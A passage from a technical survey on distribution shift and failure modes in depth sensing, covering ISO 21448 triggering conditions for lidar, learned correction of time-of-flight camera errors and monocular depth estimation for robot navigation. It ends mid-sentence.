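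Wrapping, multipath and pile-up all fit ISO's published definitions, although the definitions do not mention them. The table classifies the three failures using vehicle lidar examples from the earlier sections.

| Sensor failure | Technical limit | Triggering condition | Wrong output | Possible hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range ambiguity | The lidar assigns late echoes to the wrong pulse | A retroreflective sign stands beyond the range limit | The sign appears much closer | Needless hard braking |
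| Multipath inside the sensor (glare) | The lens scatters light between pixels | A child stands under a stop sign | Glare hides the child's weaker return | Failure to brake |
| Ambient light | An early photon blocks later ones | Strong sunlight falls on the scene | A false surface appears nearby, or a distant object disappears | Needless or late braking |

A second sensor may prevent the hazard. ISO uses the term "multiple-point functional insufficiency" for a weakness that causes harm only in combination with weaknesses in other components. But one triggering condition can affect several sensors at once. Low sun can blind a camera and add noise to lidar measurements, so an engineer cannot assume the two will fail independently.

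ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers test the known hazardous scenarios and, if necessary, change the system or restrict its use. They must also estimate the remaining risk from hazardous scenarios they have not identified, which they compare with an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate based on traffic statistics. After release, they monitor the vehicles for new problems.

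Engineers can use the forward model to identify some hazardous scenarios easily before any test. For a lidar with evenly spaced pulses, they can calculate where a sign beyond the range limit will appear. Multipath is harder to predict because engineers know the mechanism but cannot list every arrangement of surfaces that produces it. ISO 21448 does not cover orchard robots, but in its terms the posts that the kiwifruit robot's camera missed were an unknown hazardous scenario until the developers tried the camera for navigation.

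Finding triggering conditions for the system as a whole still depends heavily on judgement. In *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, Wan (2025) found no mature method for identifying them systematically and proposed a structured database that links scenarios, insufficiencies and dangerous manoeuvres. Such a database can help engineers combine factors, but they still have to think of the factors themselves.

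### Rules for learned components

The scope of ISO 21448 includes insufficiencies of AI algorithms. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals more specifically with AI in road vehicles. It covers wrong outputs from a working AI component, as well as systematic errors and random hardware errors. It focuses mainly on machine learning, but not on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

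The document sets out a framework for the whole life of an AI component. Developers derive safety requirements for the component and consider whether their data are complete and of good quality. They design the surrounding system to control failures, test the result, and assemble evidence for an argument that the risk is acceptable. For an obstacle detector trained on scanning lidar, developers could check whether the data include the glare that a solid-state lidar would produce.

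Limits are harder to write for such a detector than for SICK's camera. An installer can check 3,000 lux with a light meter and 2 m with a tape measure. No comparable instrument measures how similar a scene is to the training data, although some networks estimate their own uncertainty. Developers can restrict a detector to certain roads, weather or times of day, but a new kind of vehicle or road sign can still appear under those conditions.

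ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026 and received a proposal in March 2026 for a new part, ISO 8800-2, which would set general requirements for AI safety. Later parts could add requirements for specific methods such as machine learning. A second edition of ISO 21448 reached the working-draft stage in July 2026, but the 2022 edition remains in force.

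## Networks that correct time-of-flight errors: shift measured directly

A network that corrects ToF errors takes a camera's flawed measurements and outputs a more accurate depth map. Most such networks are trained on simulated scenes but used on real ones, so they face a distribution shift as soon as they are deployed. Because they output distances, researchers who know the true depth of a test scene can measure in centimetres how much error the shift adds.

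### Why the training scenes are simulated

Training requires flawed measurements paired with the true depth at every pixel. A ToF camera supplies the measurements in a fraction of a second, but measuring the true depth takes a far more accurate scanner, and someone then has to align its results with the camera's pixels. For a simulated scene, a simulator can compute the true depth directly from the scene's geometry.

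Guo, Frosio and colleagues (2018), in *Tackling 3D ToF Artifacts Through Learning and the FLAT Dataset*, describe how such a simulation works. The software sends an impulse of light into a virtual scene, follows its reflections and records how much light reaches each pixel in each of 1,000 time slices, which last 50 picoseconds each. This record, a(τ), includes the direct return and all the detours. A camera's raw sample is then

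i = ∫ a(τ) f(τ) dτ,

where f(τ) is the camera's response to light that arrives after a delay τ. Rendering a scene takes about ten hours of processor time, but the record does not depend on the camera. The same record can therefore produce samples for a camera with different modulation frequencies. For the Kinect v2, Guo and colleagues measured f by moving a flat target to known distances, and they copied the camera's noise from repeated recordings of 15 real scenes. The result was FLAT, a dataset of 2,000 simulated measurements.

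Every simulated surface in FLAT is diffuse, meaning that it scatters light evenly in all directions, as matt paint roughly does. FLAT therefore contains no glass, polished metal or mirrors. The noise model assumes constant ambient light, as in a typical room. Most of the textures are approximate because the software adds them after tracing the light. A black stripe on a simulated wall darkens the wall's pixels, but the wall still reflects as much light onto nearby surfaces as it would without the stripe.

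### DeepToF and FLAT

*DeepToF* (Marco, Hernandez and colleagues, 2017) presented one of the first networks for this task, designed for ordinary cameras with a single modulation frequency. The network's only input is a depth map. As the phasor sums showed, one pixel measured at one frequency contains no sign of multipath, so the network has to infer the error from the shapes around the pixel. Marco and colleagues argued that this is feasible because the light source sits next to the lens, so most of the surfaces that send indirect light to a pixel are visible in the same image.

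They had only 25 simulated scenes, which gave 1,050 depth images across different viewpoints and surface colours, so they trained the network in two stages. In the first, it learned to compress and reconstruct 6,000 real depth images, which does not require the true depth. In the second, they froze the half that compresses the images and trained the other half to output corrected depth, using the simulated images paired with their true depth. Without the first stage, the variance of the error from image to image was three times as large.

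Marco and colleagues tested DeepToF on real arrangements of panels and boxes whose geometry they had measured. The network brought half of the pixels to within 5 cm of the true depth, whereas three quarters of the camera's raw readings were off by more than 9 cm. It did less well outside the range of its simulated training data. Most of the training depths were between 1.5 and 4 m, and the network corrected a box very close to the camera poorly. The training surfaces reflected 30% to 80% of the light, and some real walls painted with a barium mixture that reflects about 85% still had an average error of about 10 cm after correction, though such bright walls also cause unusually strong multipath. The researchers expected the method to fail on extremely glossy or transparent surfaces.

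Guo and colleagues' network works on the Kinect v2's nine raw samples instead of its depth map. One part aligns samples that the camera took at slightly different times, and another removes multipath and noise. The usual formulas then unwrap the phase and calculate the distance. Versions that output depth directly had larger errors, which the researchers attributed to the network having to learn an arctangent already known from physics. The formulas are the same for simulated and real samples, so this step cannot overfit the simulation. In a real recording of a corner, the network reduced multipath distortion. In another recording, it failed on a shiny door handle, a kind of surface missing from the FLAT dataset.

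### Inputs that reveal multipath

Agresti, Schäfer and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Deep Networks for ToF Depth Refinement*, gave their network more direct evidence of multipath. Their camera measures at 20, 50 and 60 MHz, the three frequencies in the earlier example of phase unwrapping. After unwrapping the readings, the software calculates five inputs for each pixel:

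d₆₀, d₂₀ − d₆₀, d₅₀ − d₆₀, A₂₀/A₆₀ − 1, A₅₀/A₆₀ − 1

Here d is the distance and A is the calibrated amplitude at each frequency. The first input is the reading to be corrected. If the light took a single path, the other four inputs are zero apart from noise.

For the earlier surface at 2.0 m, with a second return of 0.3 relative strength on a path that reads 1.0 m longer, the five inputs are 2.09 m, 0.13 m, 0.05 m, 0.57 and 0.14. A single surface at 2.09 m would give 2.09 m and four zeros. The network therefore receives the same clues that engineers use to flag multipath, but it learns from examples how large a correction to make.

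The network has two branches. One shrinks the image so it can take in a wide area, because the indirect light may come from a distant part of the scene. The other works at full resolution to preserve edges. The researchers trained both on 40 simulated scenes with depths from about 0.5 to 10 m, again with only diffuse surfaces.

### Three kinds of domain adaptation

Domain adaptation adjusts a model to new conditions, often using unlabeled data from those conditions. Agresti and colleagues recorded 97 real office scenes without measuring their true depth and used them in three ways. Each relies on a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell two kinds of data apart while the first network learns to make them indistinguishable.

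- Input adaptation changes the simulated measurements until the discriminator cannot distinguish them from real ones. The correction network then trains on the changed measurements, paired with the original true depths. A penalty keeps the geometry the same during the change. Without this penalty, the error on a set of real validation scenes was 8.70 cm instead of 1.88 cm.
- Feature adaptation applies the discriminator to values inside the correction network. Training pushes the network to produce similar internal values for simulated and real scenes.
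- Output adaptation gives the discriminator a flawed depth map together with a map of its errors. Using simulated scenes, the discriminator learns to distinguish the true errors from the network's estimates. The network then learns to produce error maps for real scenes that the discriminator accepts as true. Showing the discriminator only the corrected depth worked less well, because the network could satisfy it with a clean depth map that did not match the scene.

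### Results on two sets of real scenes

The researchers tested the networks on two sets of eight real scenes with known depth. One set shows objects inside a wooden box, whose walls cause strong multipath. The other shows parcels, mostly on tabletops with no walls beside them. The table gives the mean absolute error.

| Method | Wooden box | Parcels |
|---|---|---|
| Raw depth at 60 MHz | 5.43 cm | 3.62 cm |
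| Raw depth at 20 MHz | 7.28 cm | 5.06 cm |
| SRA (model-based, no training) | 5.11 cm | 3.37 cm |
| DeepToF (uses only 20 MHz) | 5.13 cm | 6.68 cm |
| DeepToF after calibration | 5.46 cm | 3.36 cm |
| Earlier network, simulated training only | 3.19 cm | 2.22 cm |
| Input adaptation | 2.40 cm | 1.74 cm |
| Feature adaptation | 2.37 cm | 1.64 cm |
| Output adaptation | 2.31 cm | 1.64 cm |

Training on simulated scenes transfers fairly well here. Agresti's 2018 network, trained without real data, removed about 40% of the error in both sets. SRA, the sparse method described earlier, removed only 6% or 7%. Agresti and colleagues attributed this to diffuse reflections, which do not arrive by the few separate paths that SRA models. So a method that uses no training data can also fail when a scene does not fit its assumptions.

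DeepToF raised the error on the parcels to 132% of the error in its 20 MHz input. The network was adding a systematic offset to its output. The researchers measured this offset on a flat wall, where there is no multipath, and subtracted it, which reduced the parcel error to 66% of the input error. But the same calibration increased the error in the wooden box from 5.13 to 5.46 cm, so a fixed offset does not fully describe the fault. They did not establish the cause, though a different camera and unfamiliar distances are both possible. Without a reference scanner, a user would not have known that the network's smooth, plausible depth map was less accurate than the camera's own.

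The drop in error from 3.19 to 2.31 cm overstates what adaptation contributed, because the two networks also differ in design. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for ToF Data Denoising with Adversarial Learning*, an earlier conference paper by Agresti, Schaefer and colleagues, provides a fairer comparison by training the same network with and without output adaptation. In the wooden box, the error was 2.74 cm with training on simulated data alone and 2.36 cm with adaptation. Adaptation reduced the error by about 14%, and the rest of the improvement came from the new design and from choosing its settings on real scenes.

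The conference paper also identifies some of what the simulated data lacked. Without adaptation, many of the remaining errors were near the edges of objects. The simulated scenes had perfectly sharp edges, without the mixed pixels that real edges produce. During training, the error on real validation scenes fell and then levelled off, because the network was overfitting the simulated data.

Adaptation still required some true depths, because the researchers chose the settings using eight more real scenes with known depth. For output adaptation, doubling the weight given to the discriminator raised the error on these scenes from 1.81 to 1.96 cm, and dividing it by 2.5 raised the error to 1.98 cm. A team with no reference measurements would have to guess this weight.

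### A change of modulation frequency

Agresti and colleagues warn that a network trained for one set of modulation frequencies will not perform very well on another, because multipath affects each frequency differently. They did not measure this drop in performance, but the phasor sum shows how it could arise.

Suppose the camera measures at 70 MHz instead of 60. For the surface in the example, the reading to be corrected is now 2.03 m, so the correction should shrink from 9 cm to 3 cm. But the difference between this reading and the one at 20 MHz grows from 13 cm to 19 cm. If the network has learned to make a larger correction when the difference is larger, it will increase the correction instead of reducing it. This is concept shift, as in the earlier example of a camera that switched from 30 to 15 MHz, so collecting more scenes with the old camera would not help.

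An engineer who knows the new modulation frequencies can use the forward model to recalculate the training data from stored light records, such as FLAT's, and retrain the network. A model-based method like SRA is easier to move to another camera because the user enters the frequencies directly. In *RADU*, Schelling, Hermosilla and Ropinski (2021) acknowledge that learned methods, including their own, do not carry over to different modulation frequencies, and they suggest designing networks that also take the sensor's properties as inputs.

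### When adaptation makes a network worse

RADU uses the same kind of inputs as Agresti and colleagues' network but treats the pixels as points in 3D space. A pixel's true position must lie along its line of sight, so the network moves each point forwards or backwards along that line in three steps. After each step, it processes the point's new neighbours in space, which may be close together or far apart in the image.

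Schelling and colleagues adapted RADU to real data through self-training. The network first learns from simulated scenes, then predicts the depth of the unlabelled office scenes. It continues training on both sets of scenes, treating its own predictions as the correct depths for the offices. The software rotates and mirrors the inputs and adds noise to them so that the network cannot simply repeat its predictions. The network updates these predictions every few rounds.

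The table shows the mean errors on the same two test sets.

| Training of RADU | Wooden box | Parcels |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenes only | 1.83 cm | 2.59 cm |
| Plus self-training on unlabelled offices | 2.11 cm | 1.63 cm |
| Plus fine-tuning on eight scenes with known depth | 1.89 cm | 1.53 cm |

Self-training reduced the error on the parcels by more than a third but increased it in the wooden box by 15%. Chance variation in the self-training is unlikely to explain these changes, because the standard deviation of the error over ten repetitions was only 0.02 cm on the parcels and 0.07 cm in the wooden box.

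Schelling and colleagues noticed that RADU's performance on the wooden box rose and fell with its performance on the simulated scenes, while its performance on the parcels followed that on the offices. Adapting the network to the offices therefore hurt its performance on the box. All the real scenes were recorded with the same model of camera, so the sensor alone cannot explain the difference. Unlabelled recordings from one place may be a poor guide to another. Eight scenes with known depth gave better results on both test sets than the unlabelled offices did.

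Agresti and colleagues describe the wooden box test set as having more multipath than the parcels, but Schelling and colleagues say the opposite. The raw error is larger in the wooden box, which fits the first description, although noise also contributes to that error. Each set has only eight scenes, so a difference of a millimetre or two between methods is weak evidence of how they would rank elsewhere. Averaging the results over both sets would have hidden the harm that self-training did in the wooden box.

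A shift can also occur entirely within simulated data. Schelling and colleagues point out that FLAT's training images mostly show isolated objects floating in space, with little around them to cause multipath, whereas its test images show complete scenes. On the test images, RADU had a mean error of 3.31 cm and Agresti and colleagues' network 6.29 cm. A third network, which converts raw samples directly to depth, averaged 6.20 cm. It did well on some scenes but tended to create false structures in others, and the researchers suspected that the difference between training and test scenes was the cause. The noise and the camera model were the same throughout, so closing this gap required more rooms in the training set rather than more realistic sensor physics. Schelling and colleagues created a new dataset of 142 box-shaped rooms, rendered from 50 viewpoints with three sets of materials. Dark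 objects and strong multipath still caused large errors in every network they tested on it.

### Noise that the network has not seen

Two newer methods add knowledge that does not come from ToF training data. GIGA-ToF, introduced by Wang, He and colleagues (2025) in *Consistent Time-of-Flight Depth Denoising via Graph-Informed Geometric Attention*, uses a graph carried over from the previous video frame. The graph links each pixel to its eight neighbours and records how similar they are. Two pixels on the same teapot remain similar as the camera approaches it. Averaging depths across frames would blur them, because the distance to every object changes when the camera moves. GIGA-ToF then smooths the raw samples along the strong links, using a formula based on the sensor's noise, so the network sets the strength of the smoothing but cannot output an arbitrary depth map.

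The researchers trained GIGA-ToF on simulated video and retrained the competing networks on the same video. They tested GIGA-ToF twice, first with the same kind of noise as in training and then with more simulated noise added at the edges of objects.

| Method | Familiar noise | With unfamiliar edge noise |
|---|---|---|
| GIGA-ToF | 1.93 cm | 4.87 cm |
| Weighted mode filter (no training) | 3.11 cm | 4.95 cm |
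| Agresti and colleagues' network | 5.64 cm | 11.53 cm |

GIGA-ToF's error was 38% lower than the untrained filter's when the test noise resembled its training noise, but less than 2% lower when the noise was unfamiliar. GIGA-ToF is still far more practical, since it takes 0.03 seconds per frame and the filter takes 24.

*Towards Robust Time-of-Flight Depth Denoising with Confidence-Aware Diffusion Model* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduces DepthCAD, which builds on Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a huge collection of ordinary pictures. Stable Diffusion produces an image by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. DepthCAD uses this process to generate clean raw samples, then converts them to depth with the usual formula. The noisy samples and a confidence map guide the process to keep the result close to the actual scene. Confidence is low where the measured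 depth changes abruptly. DepthCAD should preserve the measurements where confidence is high and rely more on the generator where it is low.

DepthCAD's mean error on FLAT was 1.48 cm, and unfamiliar edge noise raised it only to 1.63 cm. This looks much more robust than GIGA-ToF, but the two papers used different data. Edge noise doubled the error of Agresti and colleagues' network in Wang and colleagues' test, but raised it only from 4.70 to 4.96 cm in the DepthCAD test. RADU's reported error varies even more, from 3.31 cm in the original paper to 11.97 cm in He and colleagues' test on FLAT. Different test images and training choices may explain these differences, so only comparisons within one paper are safe.

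Both groups also ran their systems on real Kinect v2 recordings, but they had no true depths and judged the results by eye. This is a particular problem for an image generator like DepthCAD, because it can draw a smooth surface where the camera measured almost nothing, and viewers cannot tell from the picture whether that surface is in the right place. When He and colleagues removed the noisy samples and left only the confidence map as a guide, the average error rose to 75 cm.

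### A more faithful noise model

Another approach is to make the simulation more accurate. *Reliable iToF Depth Sensing via Sensor-Intrinsic Uncertainty Modeling and State-Space Restoration* (Du, Deng and colleagues, 2026) does this for random noise. Many simulators add noise of the same strength to every pixel, or noise that depends only on distance. In a real camera, depth readings from a black surface are noisier than those from a white one at the same distance. If the black surface returns a tenth as much light, then by the shot-noise formula its depth is about three times as noisy in the dark, and up to ten times as noisy when background light or electronic noise dominates.

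Du and colleagues therefore calculated the noise separately for each pixel, starting from the raw samples. The variance of sample n is

σₙ² = a·rₙ(D) + σ_dark²

where a is the strength of the returned signal and rₙ(D) is the sample's response to a surface at distance D. The first term is shot noise. The second, σ_dark², is the noise that remains when the camera's light is off. The next step converts the noise in the samples to noise in the distance:

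σ_D² = the depth entry of (JᵀΣ⁻¹J)⁻¹

Here Σ contains the sample variances, and J describes how much each sample changes with distance and with signal strength. If a small change in distance alters the samples a lot, noise affects the estimated depth less. The simulator then adds a random error with standard deviation σ_D to the true depth of each pixel.

To check the noise model, the researchers recorded a flat target at distances from 0.5 to 1.5 m, and black, grey and white surfaces at 1.5 m. The predicted noise differed from the measured noise by 7.7% on average. They then trained the same network with three kinds of simulated noise. All three had the same average variance and differed only in how that variance was distributed across the image. For the test on real data, they used 200 still scenes in which the camera's raw depth had a mean error of 7.21 mm.

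| Noise in the training data | Error on simulated scenes | Error on real scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Same strength everywhere | 3.42 mm | 5.82 mm |
| Depends on distance | 3.08 mm | 5.36 mm |
| Depends on distance and returned signal | 2.78 mm | 5.04 mm |

After training with the most detailed noise model, the network removed 2.17 mm of the raw error on real scenes, compared with 1.39 mm after training on uniform noise. This is probably because training data with uniform noise never contains a steady white wall next to a fluctuating black cabinet, so the network is unlikely to learn to smooth the wall gently and the cabinet much more. Two other network designs also improved on real scenes when trained with the full noise model instead of distance-dependent noise, so the benefit does not depend on one architecture.

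The results on simulated scenes are weaker evidence because Du and colleagues generated the test noise with their own model, so a network trained on noise from that model was bound to have an advantage. The real scenes are a fairer test, and the ranking there is the same.

The final version of the network also gives more weight to noisy pixels during training and penalises errors at edges. Its error was 2.54 mm on simulated scenes and nearly twice that, 4.87 mm, on real ones. The synthetic-to-real gap may not account for the whole increase, because the scenes and the way of determining the true depth also differed.

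For the real scenes, Du and colleagues produced the reference depth by averaging 100 frames from the same camera at a higher exposure, which removes most of the random noise but leaves multipath in place. If a corner reads 5 cm too far in both the input and the reference, a network is not penalized for leaving that error uncorrected. The 4.87 mm figure therefore measures the remaining noise and cannot be compared with the centimetre errors in the wooden box, where the reference came from a separate stereo system. Du and colleagues leave multipath, motion and temperature drift to future work. Their noise model also has no separate term for ambient light, so a network trained with it indoors could encounter noise it was not trained on beside a sunny window.

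## Learned depth on robots: missing pixels, wrong scale and invented surfaces

The networks in the last section corrected a ToF camera's measurements. Robots also use networks that estimate depth from an ordinary colour photograph, either instead of a depth sensor or to fill the pixels where a sensor returns nothing. The largest, trained on tens of millions of images, recover the shape of most scenes well. They estimate how far away the scene is less reliably, and they sometimes add surfaces that do not exist.

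### Why one photograph fits many scenes

In a simple camera, an object of height H at distance Z forms an image of height

h = FH/Z,

where F is the focal length of the lens. Doubling both H and Z leaves h unchanged, so a chair 1 m tall at a distance of 4 m looks the same as a half-size model of it at 2 m. The same is true of a whole room if every length in it changes by the same factor. The lens adds a second ambiguity, because doubling the focal length enlarges an object in the image as much as halving its distance does.

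*Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes metric depth, which is in metres, from relative depth, which has no fixed scale. If D is a correct relative depth map, so is αD for any positive α. Some networks also leave the offset undetermined, so αD + β is correct too.

A network that estimates depth in metres from a photograph has to get the scale from clues such as objects of familiar size. A photograph of a blank wall has no such clues, so the wall could be 1 m or 5 m away. The network then has to rely on which distances were common in its training data, as a network does when given a wrapped phase. The photograph is more ambiguous, because it fits a continuous range of distances, while a wrapped phase fits only a short list.

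### How often the scale is wrong

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *What the Averages Hide*, tested 11 recent network architectures on 4,406 photographs of everyday scenes from seven datasets. They ran all 11 with the true camera settings, such as focal length, and seven of them also without those settings, for a total of 18 evaluations.

An image counted as a failure if fewer than half of its pixels came within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. To find the cause, the researchers calculated one scale correction for each image:

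s* = median(g/p),

where g is the true depth of a pixel and p is the predicted depth. Suppose a network puts a table at 3 m and the wall behind it at 4.5 m, when they are really at 2 m and 3 m. Both ratios are 0.67, so multiplying the whole depth map by 0.67 corrects it.

The failure rate ranged from 7.7% of images in the best evaluation to 44.0% in the worst. In 78.8% of all failures, only the scale was wrong, meaning that at least 90% of the pixels were within the factor of 1.25 after the correction. Multiplying by s* turned 98.3% of the failures into passes. No practical method could do quite as well, because s* uses the true depth of every measured pixel.

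The definition of failure also makes scale errors look more common. A scale error slightly above 25% can fail an entire image, whereas a shape error has to spoil half the pixels. But a second analysis without a pass/fail threshold gave a similar result, attributing 93% of the logarithmic error in the failed images to overall scale.

Average accuracy can hide these failures. The network MoGe-3 got nearly the same average share of pixels right on the KITTI and ETH3D datasets, but it failed on 0.3% of KITTI images and 5.5% of ETH3D images. MoGe-3's failure rate fell from 23.8% to 7.7% when it was given the true camera settings, so a robot maker can prevent many failures by calibrating the camera.

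### Empty tables and printed posters

Different networks often failed on the same images. At least six of the 11 architectures failed on 387 images, and 218 of these came from HAMMER, a dataset of indoor scenes, mostly filmed around a table. In 169 of the 218, the table was empty. All 11 architectures failed on 16 images, including ten of empty tables from HAMMER. Every architecture placed those ten tables too far away, and a network called MoGe-2 overestimated their distances by factors of 1.6 to 4.0.

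Several networks would therefore all give too large a distance to the table, and their agreement would mislead a robot that compared them. The same problem occurs when a ToF camera's modulation frequencies all give the same wrong distance for an object beyond their combined range.

The MA-DepthMap architecture succeeded on 154 of the 165 HAMMER images on which at least nine architectures failed. It was also the only one that tended to underestimate depth throughout HAMMER, so Jiang and colleagues did not take its success as evidence that it had inferred scale from the image.

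HAMMER also allows a controlled test, because a robot arm carried the camera along the same path twice, once with objects on the table and once without. Across 371 pairs of images, the objects lowered the average failure rate from 49% to 30% and reduced the scale error of 10 of the 11 architectures. The improvement was almost the same when the researchers calculated the scale from the background alone, so the objects helped the networks estimate the scale of the whole scene. But the pairs came from only six scenes, and objects add texture and edges as well as familiar sizes, so familiar sizes may not be the only cause of the improvement.

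More detail does not always help. In four recordings of boards covered with printed posters or patterned wrapping, the networks typically underestimated depth by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. Recordings of plain boards showed no such consistent error. A printed picture can be any size, so it may suggest the wrong scale. But the viewpoints also differed between recordings, so the prints may not explain the whole effect. Underestimating depth makes a robot stop too early, while overestimating it may cause the robot to hit the table.

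### Changing one part of a scene at a time

*Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (Nugent, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine depth models on computer-generated scenes changed in 12 controlled ways. The 38 original scenes each contained a chair, desk, cabinet, fish or cactus, and the changes produced 13,693 variations.

They measured how much each model's error varied between versions of the same scene. Averaged over the models, this variance was 0.18 for changes in lighting, 0.31 for a new material on the object, 0.35 when bars partly hid the object and 0.42 when the camera rolled sideways. It was highest, at 0.55, when they changed the focal length and moved the camera so that the object stayed roughly the same size in the image. The ranking depends partly on how large the researchers made each change, because changes in lighting and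 camera rotation have no common unit.

Nugent and colleagues matched each prediction to the object's true scale and offset before measuring the error. The errors they report are therefore errors of shape, in addition to the scale errors Jiang and colleagues found.

The models worked well in new lighting, but an overexposed or blurred photograph may no longer contain the information needed to estimate depth. Peng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Depth Anything to Adverse Imaging Conditions with Events*, selected blurred photographs from three datasets and ran Depth Anything V2, a widely used network, on them. Only 36% to 63% of its depths came within 25% of the reference, which was Depth Anything's own output for sharp photographs of the same scenes. The figures therefore show that blur changed the output, but not how accurate either output was.

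### Filling the gaps in a ToF depth map

A robot with a depth sensor can use the sensor's measurements to set the scale of learned depth. Pushparaju, Mattam and Arab (2026), in *Bootstrap Perception Under Hardware Depth Failure for Indoor Robot Navigation*, did this on a small indoor robot with a ToF camera and a lidar that scans a single horizontal plane. They drove it by remote control along a university corridor with polished floors and glass walls. On average, 45% of the camera's pixels had no valid depth, rising to 78% in the worst 459-frame stretch. These figures count everything beyond 5 m as missing, so some of the missing pixels may have covered distant parts of the corridor.

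The system fills the gaps in four steps:

1. A small version of the network Depth Anything 3 estimates a relative depth d̂ for every pixel of the colour image.
2. The software takes the pixels whose ToF reading the camera rates as reliable and calculates s = median(d_ToF/d̂).
3. It multiplies every d̂ by s to get metres.
4. It keeps each reliable ToF reading between 5 cm and 5 m and uses the scaled estimate everywhere else.

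Suppose three reliable pixels read 1.2, 1.5 and 3.3 m, and the network gives them relative depths of 0.4, 0.5 and 1.0. The ratios of measured to relative depth are 3.0, 3.0 and 3.3, so the scale factor s is 3.0. If a glass door has no ToF reading and a relative depth of 0.8, the software places it at 2.4 m.

A few wild readings have little effect on the median, but the median cannot correct an error that most readings share. If multipath made most of the surviving distances 10% too long, the filled distances would be 10% too long too. A single multiplier also cannot correct an unknown offset in the network's output. With an offset, s would depend on whether the surviving pixels were near or far.

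In the worst stretch, about 81,000 pixels per frame were still valid, and the standard deviation of s was less than 8% of its mean. The scale was therefore steady, but it may still have been wrong. Pushparaju and colleagues state that the scale becomes unreliable when fewer than about 5% of the pixels are valid, but the valid share never fell that low in their recordings. Even 5% of the image is about 18,000 pixels, so the position of those pixels probably matters more than their number. If they all lay on one patch of floor, they would give little information about the rest of the corridor.

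### Obstacles that are not there

The robot's navigation software divides the floor into small cells and marks those that contain an obstacle. Adding the learned depth to the lidar raised the number of occupied cells in the corridor from 2,295 to 3,546, a 55% increase. Adding the ToF camera's own depth instead raised it by 33%. Some of the cells added by the learned depth were useful, because the network detected chairs and tables behind a glass wall where the camera had returned nothing.

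Others were false, with a false-positive rate of 5.2% in the worst stretch. Pushparaju and colleagues attributed 49.3% of these false obstacles to structures that the network wrongly predicted in free space and 18.1% to the safety margin that the software adds around obstacles. Another 34.6% lay where the ToF camera had no valid depth. These shares add up to 102%, so the categories may overlap. The reference map was also incomplete because the researchers had made it without learned depth, so some obstacles counted as false in the camera's gaps could have been real.

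An invented obstacle may only make the robot stop or take a detour. It is more dangerous if the network overestimates the distance when it fills a gap, as Basler's gap-filling feature could. When learned depth replaced the sensors completely, the map contained only 77% of the reference obstacles, compared with all of them when learned depth was added to the sensor data.

The researchers also trained a smaller network that runs ten times as fast. Retraining one version on corridor images reduced its typical error in a building lobby from 2.16 m to 0.38 m, but increased its error in a standard set of indoor scenes from 0.51 m to 1.55 m. Between 30 cm and 1 m from the camera, where mistakes most easily cause collisions, its depth estimates were within 25% of the true value for only 9% of pixels, compared with 71% for the larger network.

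In a simulated corridor, this small network still guided a robot to its goal without a collision in nine of ten runs, the same result as with perfect depth. This is weak evidence of safety because the simulator had no reflective surfaces or ToF failures, and the robot did not use the gap-filling method. Pushparaju and colleagues tested that method only on recordings, where a wrong depth could not affect the robot's path.

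### Glass, metal and unfamiliar sensors

Glass and polished metal cause wrong readings as well as gaps. Networks may also have few correct examples of these materials to learn from. Liu and colleagues note that indoor datasets recorded with depth sensors often have gaps or false depths at windows and mirrors.

Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *UA-Depth*, introduce a network that repairs depth maps of such objects for robot arms. It starts with a relative depth map from Depth Anything V2 and scales it to the sensor's measurements, but it does not trust all of them equally. Each valid pixel gets the weight

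w = exp(−r/τ),

where r is the disagreement between the sensor and a first scaled estimate, and τ sets how much disagreement is tolerable. If the sensor has measured the table behind a drinking glass instead of the glass itself, that pixel should count for less. The network fills the gaps with the scaled depth and then refines the whole map in five rounds. It also produces an uncertainty map, which controls how strongly the colour image and the sensor depth influence each part of the next round.

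The researchers trained UA-Depth on two synthetic datasets and one recorded with the RealSense L515, a direct ToF camera. They tested it on eight other datasets, none of which uses a ToF sensor in the main comparison. Some use stereo cameras, which calculate depth from how far objects shift between two views. Others use cameras that project a pattern onto the scene and measure how it deforms.

Cao and colleagues measured the shift from the training data by comparing four properties of the sensor depth on objects: how much was missing, how wrong the valid pixels were, what shape the holes had, and a combined score. They compared missing depth using the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the missing share would have to change to turn one dataset's distribution into the other's. The distance was 0.347, or 34.7 percentage points, for ROBI, a dataset of shiny industrial parts in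 which 46.8% of object pixels were missing, compared with 12.1% in the training data.

| Test dataset | Type of sensor | Object pixels without depth | Combined shift score | Repaired pixels within 5% of true depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-LESS | Projected pattern | 3.1% | 0.47 | 95.7% |
| HouseCat6D | Stereo | 11.1% | 0.47 | 86.5% |
| YCB-V | Projected pattern | 13.3% | 0.51 | 93.7% |
| GraspNet-Trans | Simulated stereo | 22.9% | 0.54 | 67.8% |
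| HAMMER | Stereo | 18.4% | 0.54 | 83.0% |
| XYZ-IBD | Projected pattern | 19.8% | 0.58 | 98.8% |
| TransCG | Stereo | 26.8% | 0.69 | 89.5% |
| ROBI | Stereo | 46.8% | 0.78 | 99.1% |

ROBI had the largest shift and the highest accuracy. Across the eight datasets, the rank correlation between the combined score and accuracy was about +0.3, so a larger shift did not predict a worse result. Missing pixels may be relatively harmless because they are flagged, whereas transparent objects often cause unflagged errors.

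A separate test on HAMMER did include ToF sensors. The same network placed 83.0% of object pixels within 5% of the true depth with a stereo camera and 83.8% with a direct ToF camera whose model was in its training data. With the Helios, an indirect ToF camera, the figure fell to 62.9%. The drop may have occurred because the network was not trained on the Helios, but the Helios may also have measured these objects less accurately.

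CDM, a competing method, has versions trained on the simulated noise of particular cameras. On the Helios, the version for the direct ToF camera got 62.3% of pixels within 5%, while the version for the stereo camera got 46.8%. In this comparison, training on one kind of ToF noise seems to have helped with another.

Improving a depth map can cause a distribution shift for the program that uses it. Cao and colleagues gave their repaired depth to VI-Net, a network that estimates the position and orientation of objects. VI-Net had been trained on raw sensor depth, and its score on a strict test fell from 17.2% to 11.4%. After retraining on repaired depth, it scored 30.3%.

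### Whether uncertainty maps find the errors

UA-Depth learns its uncertainty U for each pixel by minimising

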